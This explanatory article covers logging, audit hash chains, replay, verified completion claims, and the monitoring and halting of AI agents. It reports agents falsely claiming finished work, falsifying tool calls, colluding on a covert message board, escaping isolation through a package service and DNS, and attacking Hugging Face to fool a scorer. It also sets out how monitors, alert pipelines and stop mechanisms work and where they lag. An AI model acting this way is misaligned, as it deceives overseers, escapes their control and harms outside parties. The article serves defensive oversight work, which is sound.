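The toy function has only 997 possible results, so a forger could easily find another event with the same hash. SHA-256 has 2<sup>256</sup> possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a match. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls, applies SHA-256 to the previous hash, a sequence number and the event. It puts these in a standard layout because the same fields in a different order would give a different hash. Its checker reports the first break and whether the cause is a gap in the numbering, a wrong link to the previous hash or a changed event.

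*aiAuthZ* suggests storing the latest hash in a locked storage bucket or a public log that accepts only additions. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that periodically writes the latest hash to a blockchain. Airlock's outside ledger serves the same purpose. With any of these methods, an attacker could still rewrite events added since the company last stored a hash elsewhere.

The outside copy should also be beyond the control of whoever runs the agent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator also controls the audit log, outsiders still have to trust the operator. A company that only wants to catch a dishonest employee can give the copy to another department, but a customer in a dispute with the company may want an independent party to hold it.

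The law doesn't necessarily require a hash chain. According to *Agent Flight Recorder*, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically but doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering.

### Three current formats

| Format | Main use | Useful features | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | Monitoring agents alongside other software | Shared names for model calls, tools and tokens | Still in development; contents of messages are optional |
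| Inspect logs | Testing models | Separate events for model calls, tools, approvals and sandbox activity | Some sandbox output is shortened |
| Harbor's ATIF | Sharing trajectories for debugging, evaluation and training | One format for several agents | No standard field for approvals |

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity. It records each operation as a span with a start and an end, and links spans into a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* includes fields for the model's name, tool arguments, results and token counts. It has none for a policy decision, an approver or a sandbox snapshot, so developers have to add their own.

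The conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August. Developers should record which version they use, because a dashboard that queries an old field name may show a blank even though the data is there.

UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that if someone corrects a test score in an Inspect log, the log keeps the original score along with the editor's name and reason. By default, Inspect saves the raw request and reply for only the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. A developer investigating a strange reply in the middle of a successful run may therefore need to switch on full logging and try to reproduce it.

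Harbor, a framework for running agents on test tasks, records their runs in the Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF). Harbor's page *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* describes version 1.4, which divides a run into numbered steps containing messages, tool calls, observations, costs and, optionally, the model's reasoning. Harbor can produce these files for Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and other agents. PyPI's *atif*, an independent Python package, implements the later version 1.8.

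Harbor's validator checks that steps are numbered consecutively and that results refer to real tool calls. It would reject a file that jumped from step 4 to step 6. But if someone removed step 5 and renumbered the rest, the file could pass, because the validator doesn't check whether the record is complete.

### Using records for debugging, evaluation and training

Developers can use a trace to see where an agent spent time and money. OpenAI's *Tracing* gives an example in which a main agent and two helpers worked for 97 seconds and used 252,468 tokens. One helper, which fetched two Notion documents, used 89,971 of them. Almost all of those were input tokens, so a developer trying to reduce the cost could start by checking how much of each document the helper needed.

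The same example shows how developers can misread a trace. OpenAI's dashboard stores an MCP tool's reply with the call, so the separate "Result" panel can be empty even when the tool worked. A blank token count means the number is unknown, not zero. OpenAI builds traces only after the agent finishes its current turn, so developers have to use live session events to follow work in progress.

In evaluation, transcripts help researchers interpret a score. They can show whether an agent failed a test because it chose a bad approach or because the test's server was down. But reading every transcript is rarely practical. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes 6,390 attempts at cybersecurity tasks, many with transcripts of more than 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, one such transcript takes more than 40 minutes to read. Researchers can use software to find unusual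 cases, but should also read a random sample to learn what the software misses.

Training can require more exact records than debugging. In reinforcement learning, the training software needs the exact tokens the model produced, because the same text can often be split into tokens in several ways. It may also need the probability the model gave each token, to compare the model that made the attempt with the updated one. ATIF has optional fields for both. According to Harbor's *Terminus-2*, Harbor's own agent collects these details only if a developer turns this on, so logs from ordinary runs may be unsuitable for this kind of training.

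### Why a replay may not repeat the run

A developer can replay a run in two ways. In a recorded replay, the harness receives the saved model replies and tool results instead of calling the model and tools. This helps with finding bugs in the harness because the input is the same each time. In a live replay, the harness calls the model and tools again, so the run may differ from the original as early as the first step.

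An agent may act differently when a task is rerun because models choose tokens partly at random. Some services accept a seed, a number that controls the random choices, but according to OpenTelemetry, reusing a seed only makes the same result "more likely". Small rounding differences on the provider's hardware can also change a token, and one different token early on can lead to a different command. The provider may also have updated the model, or a website may have changed.

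A saved conversation doesn't include everything the agent had. Harbor's *Loading trajectories* warns that loading a trajectory doesn't restore the sandbox's files. A model could then read in its history that it had created a spreadsheet, but not find it in the folder. Restoring a snapshot from the same moment fixes this if the snapshot covers the right files. Converting an ATIF file for use by another agent may also drop system messages and anything that isn't text.

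A live replay can also repeat real effects. If the original run sent an email or paid an invoice, the developer should connect the replay to test services.

### Accepting completed work only on evidence

A system can also check its records before accepting an agent's claim that it has finished a task. These claims are sometimes false. In Singh and Srinivasa's tests, an agent said it had published a report after the policy check had refused every attempt. A system that required a delivery record from the gateway would have rejected the claim.

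Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, describe a system that works this way:

1. The agent submits a claim stating what it has finished, along with references to the evidence and a note of anything missing.
2. A separate verifier checks 11 conditions. For example, the claim must match the current goal, the evidence must be strong enough, someone must be responsible for the task, and no known problem may remain open.
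3. If every condition holds, the system accepts the work. If not, it withholds acceptance and either sends the task back for repair or stops it.
4. The log links the decision to the exact claim and evidence that the verifier used.

The verifier can read the work but can't change it. If it could fix a failed program and then approve its own fix, nobody would have checked the fix independently, and the log would no longer record checking and repair separately.

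The study provides little evidence that the system improves results. The verifier accepted 1,791 of 1,800 claims, or 99.5%, but nearly all the claims came from tests and other artificial activity. Only 17 checks came from production work, and the verifier accepted nine and blocked eight. The records give only a generic reason for the eight blocks, so readers can't tell whether the blocks were correct. Nguyen and Tran also didn't compare the system with one that had no verifier.

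Nguyen and Tran tested a second, rule-based checker without letting it affect the outcome. It marked 518 claims as risky, and only two of those warnings were correct. Acting on the warnings would have delayed hundreds of sound claims, so they used the checker only for advice.

The method works best when the evidence comes from something other than the agent. For the spreadsheet of falling sales, the verifier could recalculate a few totals from the original database. A file in which the agent wrote "all totals checked" would add little evidence. For low-risk tasks, collecting and checking evidence may take more effort than correcting an occasional mistake.

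### Missing reasoning and shortened output

A record of an agent's actions may not show why it took them. Some providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning, or an encrypted copy that the developer can't read. OpenTelemetry has a field for the number of reasoning tokens, so a trace may show that the model used 5,000 reasoning tokens without including their text.

Even full reasoning text can be unfaithful, meaning it omits or misstates what influenced the model. A model might cite a clearance sale as its reason for cutting a price when it had followed a prompt injection. The text is still useful evidence, and METR and Redwood Research relied on it to explain the attack on Hugging Face. An investigator should compare it with what the model read and did, and treat an explanation as uncertain if no other record supports it.

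Recorded output can be incomplete too. Inspect's sandbox events keep at most the first 100 lines of an input or output, so an important error on line 1,400 would be missing from the event. When a tool result is shortened, Inspect's tool event records its size in bytes before and after. For important commands, a developer can save the full output as a separate file and put the file's hash in the log.

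### Private data, retention and volume

Logs can collect private data from every system that an agent uses. A trace of the sales agent might contain customers' addresses, the text of emails and a password that someone pasted into a request. OpenTelemetry warns that messages, tool arguments and results may contain sensitive information, so its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* makes recording the content of messages optional.

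Leaving the content out of the log protects privacy but makes many incidents impossible to explain. A compromise is to record identifiers, decisions and token counts for every run, and keep the content in encrypted storage that few people can open. Components should remove known secrets before writing to the log. The proxy, for instance, should record a request before it replaces a placeholder with the real key. Automatic removal will miss some secrets, especially encoded ones, so logs need access controls as strict as those on the original data. Copies sent to an outside monitoring service or used for training need the same controls.

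Deleting private data by removing an old event breaks a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the content, storing it separately and putting only its hash in the chain. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content, keeps the hash and records the erasure as a new event. An auditor can still verify what the system decided and when. The remaining hash could give away a short value such as a phone number, since someone could hash every possible number and look for a match. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this, if the system erases that value along with the content.

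The operator has to decide how long to keep each kind of data. A company might keep approvals for years to settle disputes but delete screenshots after a few weeks. The same schedule should cover snapshots of the sandbox, because deleting a customer's address from the log achieves little if a snapshot still contains it.

Long runs can also produce very large logs. In the earlier example, resending a conversation that grew to 100,000 tokens added up to about five million tokens of input. At roughly four bytes per token, a log that saved every input would be about 20 MB, compared with 0.4 MB if it saved each message once. Inspect now stores repeated messages once and compresses its logs more efficiently. UK AISI reports that the two changes make logs about ten times smaller on typical agent benchmarks, with larger savings on longer tasks.

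## Monitoring a running agent and stopping it

Logs help investigators explain what an agent did, but preventing further harm requires noticing the problem and stopping the agent while it is still working. One person can watch one agent, but in July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in one set of cybersecurity experiments, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). At that scale, other models have to do most of the monitoring.

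### OpenAI's monitoring system

In August 2026, OpenAI described a multi-stage monitoring system. Activation classifiers first check the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power. The investigators examine the agent's tool calls, any readable reasoning and the full sequence of its actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

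According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), by October the stages after the classifiers were a reviewing model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response.

The full sequence of actions matters because a single action can look normal. In one run, a model noticed that a resource it had been using was missing. It then explored the same user's other machines, and tried and failed to enter other OpenAI employees' machines. Any one of those connections could have been ordinary work. OpenAI found this case when it replayed a small set of tasks in which a model had misbehaved, this time with a monitor that follows whole runs. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed, including this case, to be of low severity. Because the tasks came from known incidents, the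 test provides little evidence of how well the safeguards would catch unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding a concern. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The two periods add up to an hour, and an agent that makes a tool call every ten seconds could make 360 calls in that time. Monitoring at this speed can cut short an attack that takes days, but stopping a single harmful email requires a check before it is sent.

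In August, OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. For Astra, which it thought might have critical hacking abilities, it required monitoring for all tool use. Its earlier monitoring had focused on internal deployments and major training runs, so it missed some runs with tools. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all use of its frontier models in research and by its own staff, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

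OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring a model took about 20% as much computing as running it. The figure varied widely between workloads, and OpenAI didn't say what share of its total computing it monitored.

Part of the system depends on the model's written reasoning, which can be unfaithful. OpenAI therefore also tests how easy each model is to monitor, during training and before release. A model is easier to catch cheating if it writes down its intention to do so.

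### A false-alarm calculation

Dangerous actions are rare, so even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. In *Models watching models*, Olickel (2026) ran a fast classifier called Jev on 220,297 real tool calls, and it flagged 3,814 (1.73%). Olickel considered Jev useful but wouldn't trust it to secure agents.

Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a day, of which 20 are dangerous. Its first classifier catches 90% of the dangerous calls and also flags 1.73% of the harmless ones. A reviewing model and then an investigating agent each keep 95% of the real alarms and 2% of the false ones. Apart from the 1.73%, these rates are invented for the example:

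| Stage | Dangerous calls still flagged | Harmless calls still flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 18 | 17,300 | 0.1% |
| Reviewing model | 17 | 346 | 5% |
| Investigating agent | 16 | 7 | 70% |

Reviewing the first classifier's flags at five minutes each would take about 1,440 hours a day, which is full-time work for 180 people. With all three stages, reviewers receive 23 alerts, but four dangerous calls never reach them. The first classifier missed two of these, so improving the later stages wouldn't catch those two.

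The result also depends on how often agents misbehave. With only two dangerous calls a day, the same system would still produce seven false alarms, and only about one alert in five would be real. Responders might start to expect false alarms just as the agents were becoming safer. Pausing whenever there is doubt would also interrupt harmless runs, two a day if the team could clear only five of the seven false alarms within 30 minutes.

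The calculation assumes that each stage is equally good at dismissing whatever false alarms it receives, but some harmless actions are hard for every stage to judge. For example, the classifier, the reviewing model and the investigating agent may all mistake an authorised security test for an attack, so the real number of false alarms could exceed seven.

### Halting a run

Suppose a monitor finds that a prompt injection has made the sales agent upload customer records to an outsider's account on a permitted storage service. A full halt has six parts:

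1. The operator stops the model's output. The control plane marks the run as ended, and the model service refuses its next request. The agent can no longer choose a new step, but a script that it has already started doesn't need the model and can keep uploading.

2. The operator freezes the sandbox, which suspends its programs without ending them. Linux can freeze all the processes in a container together, and a hypervisor can pause a whole virtual machine. This stops the script and keeps the contents of its memory for investigators. It doesn't affect anything the agent started on another machine.

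3. The operator revokes the agent's credentials at the services that issued them, not just in the vault. This includes any keys that the agent created or found during the run. Some services can't cancel an access token early, so it may keep working until it expires.

4. The operator cuts the sandbox's network access. The egress proxy has to close existing connections as well as refuse new ones, or the upload could resume when someone unfreezes the sandbox. The block should also cover internal services that agents share, such as a package store.

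5. The operator preserves the evidence by saving the sandbox's memory and files and copying the logs from the harness, gateway and proxy. Automatic deletion has to be off first. In the earlier Kubernetes example, the controller would otherwise delete the sandbox and its storage at 18:00. The saved copy may contain customer records and working keys, so investigators should restrict access to it and open it without a network connection.

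6. The company deals with effects outside the sandbox. Investigators use the gateway and proxy records to list the actions that succeeded and those whose outcome is unknown. The company can ask the storage service to remove the records, warn the affected customers, and cancel emails or scheduled jobs that haven't run yet. It can't be sure that nobody copied the records first.

An operator shouldn't wait for each part to finish before starting the next. While data is leaving, cutting the network is as urgent as stopping the model, so a single emergency command should start the first four parts at once.

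A sudden halt can also cause damage. If a shop's agent is stopped at the fortieth of 100 price changes, the shop is left with a mixture of old and new prices. If an agent is wasting money but not harming anyone, it may be better to let it finish its current action before pausing it.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

During the cybersecurity tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI intended to prevent the agents from reaching the internet or communicating with one another. The agents did both through Artifactory, the shared package service.

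OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full hacking abilities. The agents got around the isolation controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of OpenAI's 26 August report, most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company didn't plan to release. The package service had become unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

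The main attack, on Hugging Face, started later, on 11 July. METR examined tests that began on 7 and 8 July, in which many agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. On the evening of 8 July, one agent set up a message board in the package service. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and by the end of 13 July about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents that aimed to trick the automatic scorer could already produce the answers their tasks required, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They broke into another company's systems partly to get around this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never built.

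Activity on the board fell after many agents' runs ended early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why those runs ended, so the decline isn't evidence that anyone stopped the attack.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, working with about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained tool calls that agents had falsified, though only on a small scale. METR took no payment for the work but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise.

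The investigation excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's planned fixes. METR also didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report. The two accounts support each other on the message board and the attack, but OpenAI is the main source for what happened inside its own network.

The cause is still uncertain. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular reinforcement learning runs encouraged this kind of behaviour and whether a developer's fixes would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

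Critics also dispute whether OpenAI followed its own rules. Its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy on dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. One sign of that level is that a model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. At that level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the July attack may have shown that the company had already passed this point. Whether it had depends partly on how new the attack was and how well defended its target was. In August, OpenAI said it had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level, but treated this as separate from the July incident.

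After the attack, OpenAI strengthened its isolation, expanded its monitoring, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold while smaller runs tested the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its existing safeguards held.

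### Stopping agents that share work

Shutting down one agent would have done little to stop the July attack. The main message board's key coordinator, as METR calls it, was the successor to the agent that set up the board. It sent only about 10% of the board's assignments during its active periods. Other agents also passed on parts of their work. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator.

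Ending every agent on 9 July would also have left their messages on the board, and unless the operator deleted them, new agents could have resumed the same projects. OpenAI started more groups of agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of them found the board and joined.

To halt a group, an operator has to stop new runs from starting, block the shared storage and then end the existing runs. The control plane must also record that these runs have ended permanently. Otherwise, crash-recovery software may restart them, as Anthropic's `wake` call restarts a failed harness.

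Deciding which agents belong to the group can be hard. Stopping only those with the same task would have missed many in July, because agents with different tasks worked together. A safer rule is to stop every agent that has used the shared storage since the first suspicious message. When the storage is a package service that everyone uses, this could mean stopping nearly every agent in the company. The operator can then check the stopped agents and release the harmless ones, which takes time but prevents the others from continuing during the check.

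### The September incident and the 35-second stop

On 20 September, an agent in training, working on a task that involved searching for information, sent questions to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured DNS server. The isolation around the training environment should have prevented this. 日本時事新聞, citing OpenAI, reports that the monitoring system detected the activity within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours later.

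This was much slower than OpenAI's August rule for the most serious alerts, which gave responders 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity. The delay alone doesn't prove that a stop mechanism failed, because people may have taken too long to decide. A faster mechanism would help if a stop order hadn't worked, but not if nobody had given one.

In November, OpenAI described Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks every research job that uses a model and stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reports that the monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to be stopped, and that when the job next requests model output, the inference service checks whether it still has permission and refuses the request.

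The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache. The inference service briefly stores recent permissions to check them faster, and a stopped job can keep using a stored permission until it expires. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The delay matters more when many agents run at once. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem. If each made a tool call every ten seconds, the group could make 35,000 calls before the stop took full effect.

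The inference service enforces the stop, so a job can be stopped even if the researcher who wrote its program didn't include a way to do so. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the service refuses requests by default, so an agent gains nothing by disabling Control Room. But a fault in Control Room can also interrupt all of OpenAI's frontier research. By November, the default refusal covered all research jobs that used frontier models, and OpenAI was extending it to others. OpenAI has separate ways to take its public models offline.

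The 35 seconds can't be compared directly with the two and a half hours in September, because the 35 seconds are counted only from the decision to stop the job. If people still took two and a half hours to decide, Control Room would make little difference to the total. OpenAI has automated the decision for one kind of incident. When the monitoring system detects that a model in research has reached the internet, it now stops the job as well as alerting the security team. Control Room stops only the model's output, so a running script could continue until an operator froze the sandbox or cut its network access.

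OpenAI investigated the cause during the 11-day pause that followed. It also added blocks in two independent layers, so that one configuration error alone shouldn't let a model online again.

### Safety cases

A pause needs a standard for deciding when work can resume, and safety cases could provide one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as arguments for deploying a system in a given context. OpenAI's proposal extends safety cases to training, with guidelines on technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation.

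A safety case makes specific claims and gives evidence for each. For a training run in which agents use tools, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The agents can't reach the internet | Settings from each network layer, and the results of attempts to escape | A supporting service with its own route out |
| Monitors will detect an attempt to escape | The share of past incidents and simulated attacks detected, and a list of the runs covered | A run without monitoring |
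| Operators can stop the whole group | Timed drills, including some in which the stopping system fails | A job that the stopping system doesn't control |
| Earlier failures won't recur | The cause of each incident, and a test of the fix | An incident that nobody can explain |

OpenAI already collects some of this evidence, although the example is not its own list. It tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal activity, and has people try to defeat the system.

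The evidence in a safety case has to cover supporting services as well as the sandbox. Agents got out through a package service in July and through DNS in September, and a safety case that examined only the virtual machines could have missed both. The evidence also applies only to the system the developer tested, so if an engineer later connects a new package service, the claim about internet access needs checking again.

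If a developer runs 100 stop drills and all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 drills without a failure. These results would apply only to the conditions in the drills, and a model that actively resisted being stopped might create different conditions.

Evidence about past incidents depends on people reporting them. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, included six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Under the company's disclosure policy, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group resolves any disagreements.

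A developer that writes its own safety case may be tempted to accept weak evidence, especially when a pause is expensive. OpenAI has said publicly that it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short, but its own safety group can review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outside assessors could make the judgement more credible. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, with a secure on-site workspace and a procedure for resolving disputes. Their work will be more useful if the assessors can also examine supporting systems that a safety case might overlook, such as package services and DNS servers.
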